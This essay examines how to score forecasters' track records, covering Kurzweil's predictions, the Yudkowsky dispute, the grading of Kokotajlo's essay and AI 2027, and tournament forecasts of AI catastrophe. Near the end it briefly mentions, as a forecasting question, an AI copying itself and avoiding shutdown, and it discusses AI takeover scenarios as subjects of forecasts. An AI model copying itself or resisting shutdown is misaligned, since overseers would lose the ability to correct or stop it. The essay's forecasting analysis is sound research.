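The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best historical comparison, because both he and other people have graded the predictions in the same book. His *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009. Kurzweil later reviewed 147 of its predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. According to King (2011), in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. Kurzweil counts the first two groups as successes, which gives 86%.

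Kurzweil also accused his critics of selection bias for dwelling on the few predictions that failed. He was right to respond by grading the whole list, but someone else should have done the grading.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade the same book. He split it into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would still have graded a fair sample. Nine of the 18 people who signed up produced 531 assessments. A second group graded the statements on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports a later, similar assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

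| Grader | Predictions for | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining predictions were partially correct or impossible to decide. Kurzweil gave himself a success rate for 2009 at least twice as high as either group of volunteers gave him.

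The instructions to Armstrong's volunteers were lenient in allowing Kurzweil two extra years and giving full credit for trivial predictions, such as that computers would get faster. But volunteers were not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word like "routinely", and whether believing the prediction would have helped that reader. An author knows what he meant, and can easily read a vague sentence in the way that makes it true.

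The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who splits this into two predictions records one miss and one hit, while a grader who treats it as one records a miss. Splitting can also hurt the forecaster. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who counts them separately records four misses instead of one.

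Dan Luu rated only 7% of Kurzweil's predictions accurate. Luu graded a list from Wikipedia that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure, so his result isn't directly comparable with the others. He also found that futurists with poor records tend to pick out a few accurate predictions and use them to promote their next ones.

None of these percentages measures skill, because they aren't adjusted for how hard the predictions were. Armstrong considers Kurzweil very bad at assessing himself but an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% is far better than chance for predictions this specific. That is plausible, but nobody measured what other informed people expected in 1999. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions and for betting against other people's rash ones. A forecaster who gets 40% of bold predictions right may know more about the future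 than one who gets every safe prediction right.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he did as much as anyone to make people take the idea seriously. He has also suggested that he saw AI coming earlier than others did. When forecasters on Metaculus changed their estimates of when a weak form of general AI would arrive, he called such updates "excruciatingly predictable" and implied that he had reached the same view years earlier.

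A writer called Jotto objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Jotto compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always says that trouble is coming and takes credit for every fall in the market. To earn a forecaster's prestige, Jotto argues, predictions have to meet four conditions:

- The forecaster made them before the event.
- They are clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened.
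- They include probabilities.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

Yudkowsky's claim that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about AI fails the second condition, because people who have read the debate still disagree about who was right. His remark about Metaculus is easier to test. If he could see which way its forecasts would move, he could have entered his own numbers early and beaten the other forecasters. He has said he avoids naming years because he fears his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that thinking about such dates is bad for people's mental health. These may be good reasons not to forecast, but without his forecasts, others cannot check whether he was ahead.

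A few weeks later, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also takes AI risk seriously, made a different argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). It lists past statements by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considers dramatic and overconfident. Two are fairly clear misses. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

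The other examples are more open to dispute. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power making a few discoveries and suddenly producing an AI that could improve itself. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson didn't foresee modern AI either. Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as stronger than they were, but whether he did depends on how strong one thinks those arguments were.

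Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He concludes only that the record is "at best fairly mixed", and that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped the claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

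Yudkowsky's defenders replied that his critics were applying a double standard. If only scored probabilities count as a track record, they argued, Garfinkel's list isn't one either, yet Jotto had shared it approvingly. They added that this definition makes track records much less important, because a track record is then only a small part of what we know about anyone's judgment. Jotto answered that when someone claims to have been right all along, it is fair to point out their statements that look wrong, even if nobody can score them.

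Jotto's answer refutes a claim to have always been right, since a single clear error disproves it, but a list of errors isn't enough to estimate how often someone is wrong. Suppose a person makes 200 independent predictions with 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated. About 20 will fail and 180 will come true, so a critic can easily find six failures and an admirer can find many successes. If the person had claimed 99% confidence each time, perfect calibration would produce six or more failures less than 2% of the time. The same six errors could therefore be consistent with good calibration or be strong evidence of overconfidence, and distinguishing the two requires the stated probabilities and a full count of predictions and outcomes.

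The defenders are right that unscored statements can be evidence, but then misses must count as well as hits. The two early predictions deserve some weight because they had dates and plainly failed, but less than a recent error would, since Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999 and has disavowed his work from before 2003. Garfinkel thinks they are still relevant because, like Yudkowsky's current view, they express great confidence in imminent doom from a new technology. Yudkowsky's early insistence that AI would matter deserves credit too, but as evidence of important ideas rather than accurate probabilities.

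A few bets provide firmer evidence. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16% and Christiano less than 8%. An AI reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. But Yudkowsky has said that he lost money betting against the rapid improvement of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Neither bet helps much in judging his confidence that AI will kill everyone.

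### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* covers the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 of 35 totally correct. The yearly figures add up to nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven wrong, although the printed totals are eight and six. Seven of nine predictions for 2022 were totally correct, compared with seven of 16 for 2024, but with so few predictions the decline could be due to chance.

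A third party did this grading, but not blind. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Lifland didn't check every score and doesn't endorse them all. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. The grader first compared this with a model that had used only 3.5 × 10²⁴, then, after a reader objected, with one that had used 3 × 10²⁵. The second model was the better comparison because the prediction was about the largest run, but the grader should have chosen the source before judging the prediction.

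The essay's predictions scored an average of 1.43 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.82 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study. The grader admits that the comparison is unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen that AI systems would write notes to themselves and pass work to one another, and that AI assistants would become useful around 2026. But he had expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and had thought that companies would build AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. He said he made his predictions by thinking through the obvious next steps for existing technology, and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

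Kokotajlo's explanation is a good one, and it suggests comparing him with other specialists. If the next steps were obvious to someone who followed the field closely in 2021, other specialists might have written much the same essay. The essay would then be evidence that specialists understood where AI was going, but weaker evidence that Kokotajlo understood it better than they did.

### Grading AI 2027

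In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each quantity, they compared the real speed of progress with the speed in the scenario, so a score of 100% means the two were equal.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
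|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they put it nearer 75%. The overall figure depends heavily on how one averages. The 65% came from averaging across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors gave computing power less weight because they think other measures better indicate how fast AI is improving. They should have fixed the weights beforehand, but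 unlike Kurzweil, they at least led with a less flattering figure.

Some scores also depended on what the authors had learned since. In the scenario, the authors estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and they later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Suppose they had thought the speed-up was 1.2 times and would reach 1.6, but it actually went from 1.0 to 1.3. Progress would be 25% of what they predicted if measured from their original starting point, but 75% if measured from the true one. Replying to an outside review by Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that this prediction's 17% score came mostly from such a revision, not from slow growth. The author added that an 80% score, which the reviewer had taken to be for revenue, was an average of revenue, which was ahead of schedule, and valuation, which was behind.

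A mistake in a graph made another score ambiguous. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace the authors intended to forecast, but 66% of the pace in the graph they published. The authors report both figures. An audit that can use only one should use the 66%, because it scores the forecast people could read in advance.

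AI Futures Project found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, but some were easy to get right. The authors admit that their description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A reader of the forum version of the grading adds that nobody can yet grade claims about whether an AI is really aligned with its makers' intentions, although much of the scenario's danger depends on those claims.

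Scoring a scenario differs from scoring its authors' beliefs. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less plausible story so they could make it more detailed. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of being entirely right. A few wrong details are therefore no sign of overconfidence, and the story's ending can still be unlikely even if most of the details prove correct.

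Comparing AI 2027 with other forecasts from the time is more informative than the 65%. AI 2027 made much the same mistake on SWE-bench Verified as the AI Digest survey for 2025, whose median forecast was also too high. But the survey's median forecast for the combined revenue of three AI companies was about half the true figure, while AI 2027's forecast for the leading company was within about 10%. Although these forecasts cover different quantities, AI 2027 clearly did better on revenue.

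Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores wouldn't settle the main disagreement about timelines. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks mean. It gives Lifland and the startup Mechanize as an example.

Ajeya Cotra's record for 2025 is much easier to judge because nobody could choose the questions or the rules to suit her. As she describes in Planned Obsolescence, she answered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, and the organisers wrote the questions and later resolved them. She found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The record is short, with only 11 questions.

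### How to audit a record

For people who never answered such a survey, an auditor has to reconstruct a similar record. Before checking any outcomes, the auditor should first collect every dated prediction the person made in a chosen period, including in comments, interviews and bets. For Kokotajlo, the 2021 essay wouldn't be enough, since people picked it out because it did well. The auditor would also need AI 2027, his other public statements, and each change in his timelines.

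Next, the auditor writes the rules for resolving each prediction, including how to split compound sentences, which source to use and how close a forecast must be to count as correct. For the computing prediction in the 2021 essay, the rule could be that the largest known training run of 2024 has to be within a factor of three of the forecast. The auditor would probably mark "The hype is building" as impossible to score. Predictions that depend on each other should be grouped so that a single surprise isn't counted several times.

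Several people who don't know who made the predictions should then grade them separately. Hiding the author of a famous essay is difficult, but people outside AI may not recognise it once the auditor has removed the name and shuffled the statements. The auditor can also test how generous the graders are by showing half of them the opposite of each prediction. If 60% of one group accept a statement and 55% of the other accept its opposite, at least some graders would accept either version.

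The fourth step is to estimate what informed contemporaries would have said, using old forecasts, surveys or simple trends. This estimate can change the verdict. In the existing grades for Kokotajlo's essay, 19 of 35 predictions were totally correct. If well-informed people in 2021 would have given each prediction a 30% chance, they would have expected about 10.5 to come true, and 19 is about three standard deviations above that if the predictions were independent. At 40% each, the gap falls to 1.7 standard deviations, and at 50%, 19 is about what they would have expected. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.1, even the gap at 30% would shrink to about 1.5 standard deviations. The grader rated each prediction's difficulty with hindsight, so we don't know which of these baselines is closest to what contemporaries would have said.

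Finally, the auditor reports which predictions nobody could score and how much they affect the result. Counting the nine partly correct or ambiguous predictions as misses gives the essay 54%, and counting them as hits gives it 80%. For example, an auditor should record the essay's prediction of widespread AI propaganda as neither a hit nor a miss unless somebody finds a way to measure such propaganda. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this prediction wrong, but also that propaganda might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing.

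## What does a short-run record say about the probability of an AI catastrophe?

An auditor can grade a prediction about benchmark scores, but not yet one about human extinction by 2100. The participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made both kinds. For the long-run questions, a catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI reducing the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these median forecasts:

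| By | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Some people outside the tournament are far more worried than either group. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, for example.

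These medians are less precise than they look. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public gave answers six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers asked about extinction in odds instead of percentages. A staff member replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less.

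Other comments there raise doubts about who the experts were. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk. A different group of AI experts might have given a different median.

### Were the accurate forecasters less worried?

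In 2025, when 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. It also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median risk estimates, with 95% intervals around each median. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to lean their way.

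This could mean that skill and worry are unrelated, or that the tournament measured skill too poorly to tell. Luck in the accuracy scores pulls every correlation with them towards zero. If R is the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from skill, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R.

A reliability of about 0.3 is plausible for scores on 38 questions. That is roughly the reliability they would have if the questions were independent and luck on a single question were ten times the typical difference in skill. A true correlation of 0.25 would then appear as 0.14. If there were no true correlation, 95% of samples of 169 people would show one between about -0.15 and 0.15, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.25 more often than detect it.

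| Reliability of the scores | How a true correlation of 0.25 would appear | Largest true correlation compatible with an observed zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Unless reliability was very low, the result still makes a strong correlation, such as 0.5, unlikely. It would be much weaker evidence about any one group. Among the 30 AI experts alone, chance could produce correlations of up to 0.36.

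The participants were also too alike in skill for a good test. Researchers had selected the superforecasters for accuracy, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 among volunteers in an open tournament, but skill varies only a third as much among these participants. Their true correlation would then be about 0.086, and scores with a reliability of 0.3 would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.047. A study would need about 1,700 people for even a 50% chance of detecting it.

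However, the narrow range of skill does matter to someone choosing among these particular participants. If the differences in skill are too small to measure, they are a poor reason to prefer one person's estimate of the probability of extinction to another's.

Even a correlation of 0.25 between skill and estimates of extinction risk couldn't explain much of the disagreement. Suppose people's estimates typically differ from the median by a factor of ten. One standard deviation of extra skill would then shift an estimate by a factor of about 1.8, up or down. Experts and superforecasters tied on skill, but they would have to be about 3.6 standard deviations apart for skill alone to explain the eightfold gap between their estimates.

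### The same near future, a different century

More resolved questions will help us judge who is right about AI catastrophe only if worried and unworried people answer them differently. Two people who give the same probability on every resolved question get the same score, however many questions there are. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

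Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people seek evidence for their views more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be true, but someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would also forecast an ordinary next few years and a terrible century, so we can't tell from this pattern which explanation is right.

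The institute used all 38 questions, which matters because a critic could get a different answer by choosing a subset. On the four well-known AI tests, the more accurate forecasters were probably also more worried, since the experts both expected faster progress and gave higher estimates of risk. The reverse may be true for green hydrogen and carbon capture, where the superforecasters were closer.

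### Does general accuracy carry over?

One argument for the superforecasters' low estimates is that superforecasters have the best-documented records. This argument holds only if whatever makes someone accurate about elections a few months away also makes them accurate about an unprecedented event decades away.

There is little evidence for or against the assumption that short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. In one study of superforecasters that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others on 25-year forecasts of slow-moving political trends, in which experts still beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some kinds of questions but were much less accurate than over two years. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a literature review by Luke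 Muehlhauser concluded that we don't know whether people with short-range skill can forecast well over long ranges.

The case for trusting the forecaster with the better short-run record weakens quickly if short-run skill only partly carries over to long-run questions. Suppose one forecaster's measured accuracy is one standard deviation better than another's, and the scores have a reliability of 0.3. There is a 68% chance that the first forecaster is really more skilled at short-run questions. If short-run and long-run skill have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the first forecaster is better at long-run questions is only 55%.

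Good general accuracy isn't clearly linked to low estimates of AI risk either. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that several forecasters whom Astral Codex Ten had singled out for strong results, including Metaculus and the Samotsvety team, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. He admits that this is a handful of names, and that he may have noticed them because they share his views. But these examples show that someone who trusts good forecasters still has to decide which ones to trust.

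### Does knowledge of AI carry over?

The experts' better results on the four AI tests suggest giving their estimates more weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds a further argument from a survey in which many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were the least worried. If learning the arguments makes people worry, low estimates may partly reflect ignorance. But people who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show which causes which.

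Rosenberg and colleagues ran a better test in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The skeptics read background material on AI risk, questioned specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study had no control group and its skeptics weren't a random sample, but unfamiliarity with the arguments clearly wasn't the main reason for their low estimates.

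Trusting the experts also assumes that people who know how fast AI will improve know what it will do to humanity. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times. If the two groups agreed on when such AI will arrive, most of the relative gap would therefore remain, and the gap in percentage points would grow.

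The 2023 study found a similar pattern. Skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. They disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Machine-learning experience helps with some of these questions, but it doesn't make someone an authority on how governments behave in an emergency.

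The disagreement wasn't mainly about the number of survivors. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median probabilities were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

### Is every record irrelevant?

Others trust neither group's numbers. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls the forecasts highly misleading as well as unreliable. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, whereas ordinary probabilities are better suited to randomness. It describes a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single number would hide how little we know.

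A range is a more honest summary of the evidence than either group's median. But some forecasting records are still relevant, because a catastrophe would have something in common with events we can score. AI would have to become powerful before it could kill billions of people, and records of forecasting AI progress are relevant to that step.

Good short-run records on AI progress may be relevant to the probability of an AI catastrophe but still leave us almost as uncertain about it. Suppose the chance of sufficiently powerful AI this century is between 60% and 90%, and the chance that such AI, if built, causes a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20%. The overall risk could then be anywhere from 0.06% to 18%, a 300-fold range. Even if a forecaster with a good record on AI progress determined the first probability exactly, the overall risk would still span a 200-fold range.

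People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. The tournament's organisers asked superforecasters and experts how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. One skeptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Questions whose answers should change minds

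The main purpose of the 2023 study was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and chose four for longer study.

A question is useful here if someone's estimate would differ a lot depending on the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%. She thinks that some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average her current one:

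0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The answer to the question could change the concerned participant's mind considerably, but she can't expect it to make her less worried on average. In the matching example, a skeptic who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 1% would move to 3.37% if a worrying event with a 20% chance happened, and to 0.41% if it didn't. Measured in bits, the answer would remove about 5% of the concerned participant's uncertainty about a catastrophe and 9% of the skeptic's. At least half of each group had a question about this informative or better.

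One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a no would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair, the Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to reduce their disagreement by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Halving the disagreement would take about 13 questions, if they were all this good and independent of each other.

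That is a small gain from eight weeks of work, but a much larger one may be impossible. If people knew of one question that would settle their disagreement, they could argue about its likely answer now and might already disagree less. Concerned participants also found questions about progress in making AI safe most informative, while skeptics favored questions about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Both sides would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, but a question about this is useful only if the peers are responding to good evidence.

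During the study, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing response from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, so the skeptics' arguments probably explain only part of the fall.

### Committing to the questions in advance

Choosing these questions beforehand prevents people from deciding in 2030 which events mattered. The participants recorded how likely they thought each event was and what they would believe if it happened. As in the example of the 25% estimate, simple arithmetic then gives what they should believe if it doesn't happen, so anyone who fails to update will have to explain why.

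People could still choose among the 33 short questions afterwards. If the two groups forecast equally well and the questions are independent, there is a 99% chance that each group will do better than the other on at least ten. Either group could then publish ten successes and omit the rest. To prevent this, the organisers should report every question and give extra weight only to those that participants rated as informative beforehand. Allowing for linked questions will be harder, because the institute doesn't know how closely its questions are linked.

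### Scoring people on what others will say

Another way to avoid waiting until 2100 is to score people on how well they predict one another's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this reciprocal scoring and propose randomly assigning very accurate forecasters to separate teams, then asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can score the answers as soon as both teams finish, even if the question is about the next century.

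The idea is that when neither team can see the other's work, each can best predict what careful people will conclude by working out the answer carefully itself. But the method can also reward teams for giving the conventional answer. If both teams privately believe 10% but expect the other to say 1%, both should say 1%, and both will get perfect scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that suitable rules can prevent collusion and lazy guessing. They still describe such scores as a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they help predict real outcomes.

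The 2022 tournament used a version of this method for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The people who predicted others best were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

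This is weak evidence that the risk is low. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. They were no better at predicting the experts.

The method may also have favoured low estimates. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, perhaps because they thought others shared their worry more than was true. If the score counts errors in percentage points, someone who predicts 0% when the median is 0.38% is off by 0.38 points, while someone who predicts 10% is off by more than nine. A worried person who assumes others are similarly worried would then score badly, even if the worry is justified.

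### What the answers in 2030 can settle

By 2030, most of the 2023 questions and many more from the 2022 tournament will have resolved, including ones about computing research, employment and nuclear weapons, which should make the accuracy scores more reliable. If the tournament reaches 100 resolved questions, and the spread of luck on each question is again ten times the spread of skill, reliability would rise to 0.5. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 between accuracy and risk estimates would then rise from about 43% to 63%, if the questions are independent.

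The institute can also check whether the people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030. If they weren't, there would be little reason to expect short-run skill to last until 2100. If they were, we would know that skill can last for eight years, which is still far short of the 78 years covered by the forecasts for 2100.

If AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, we will learn almost nothing about whether the experts or the superforecasters were right. The experts gave that outcome a 99.65% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.99%, so it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. Another year without a catastrophe doesn't prove the skeptics right, because both groups predicted it.

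How much the other results should matter depends on how likely we think skill is to carry over. Suppose someone has no initial preference between the two groups, and the 2030 results give a 91% chance that the concerned group forecasts AI better. If there is a 20% chance that the better group is also right about 2100, and the results are otherwise irrelevant, the probability that the concerned group is right about 2100 is

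0.2 × 91% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

With an 80% chance that skill carries over, it would be 83%. Anyone who plans to use the 2030 results should write down their estimate of the chance that skill carries over before seeing which group did better.
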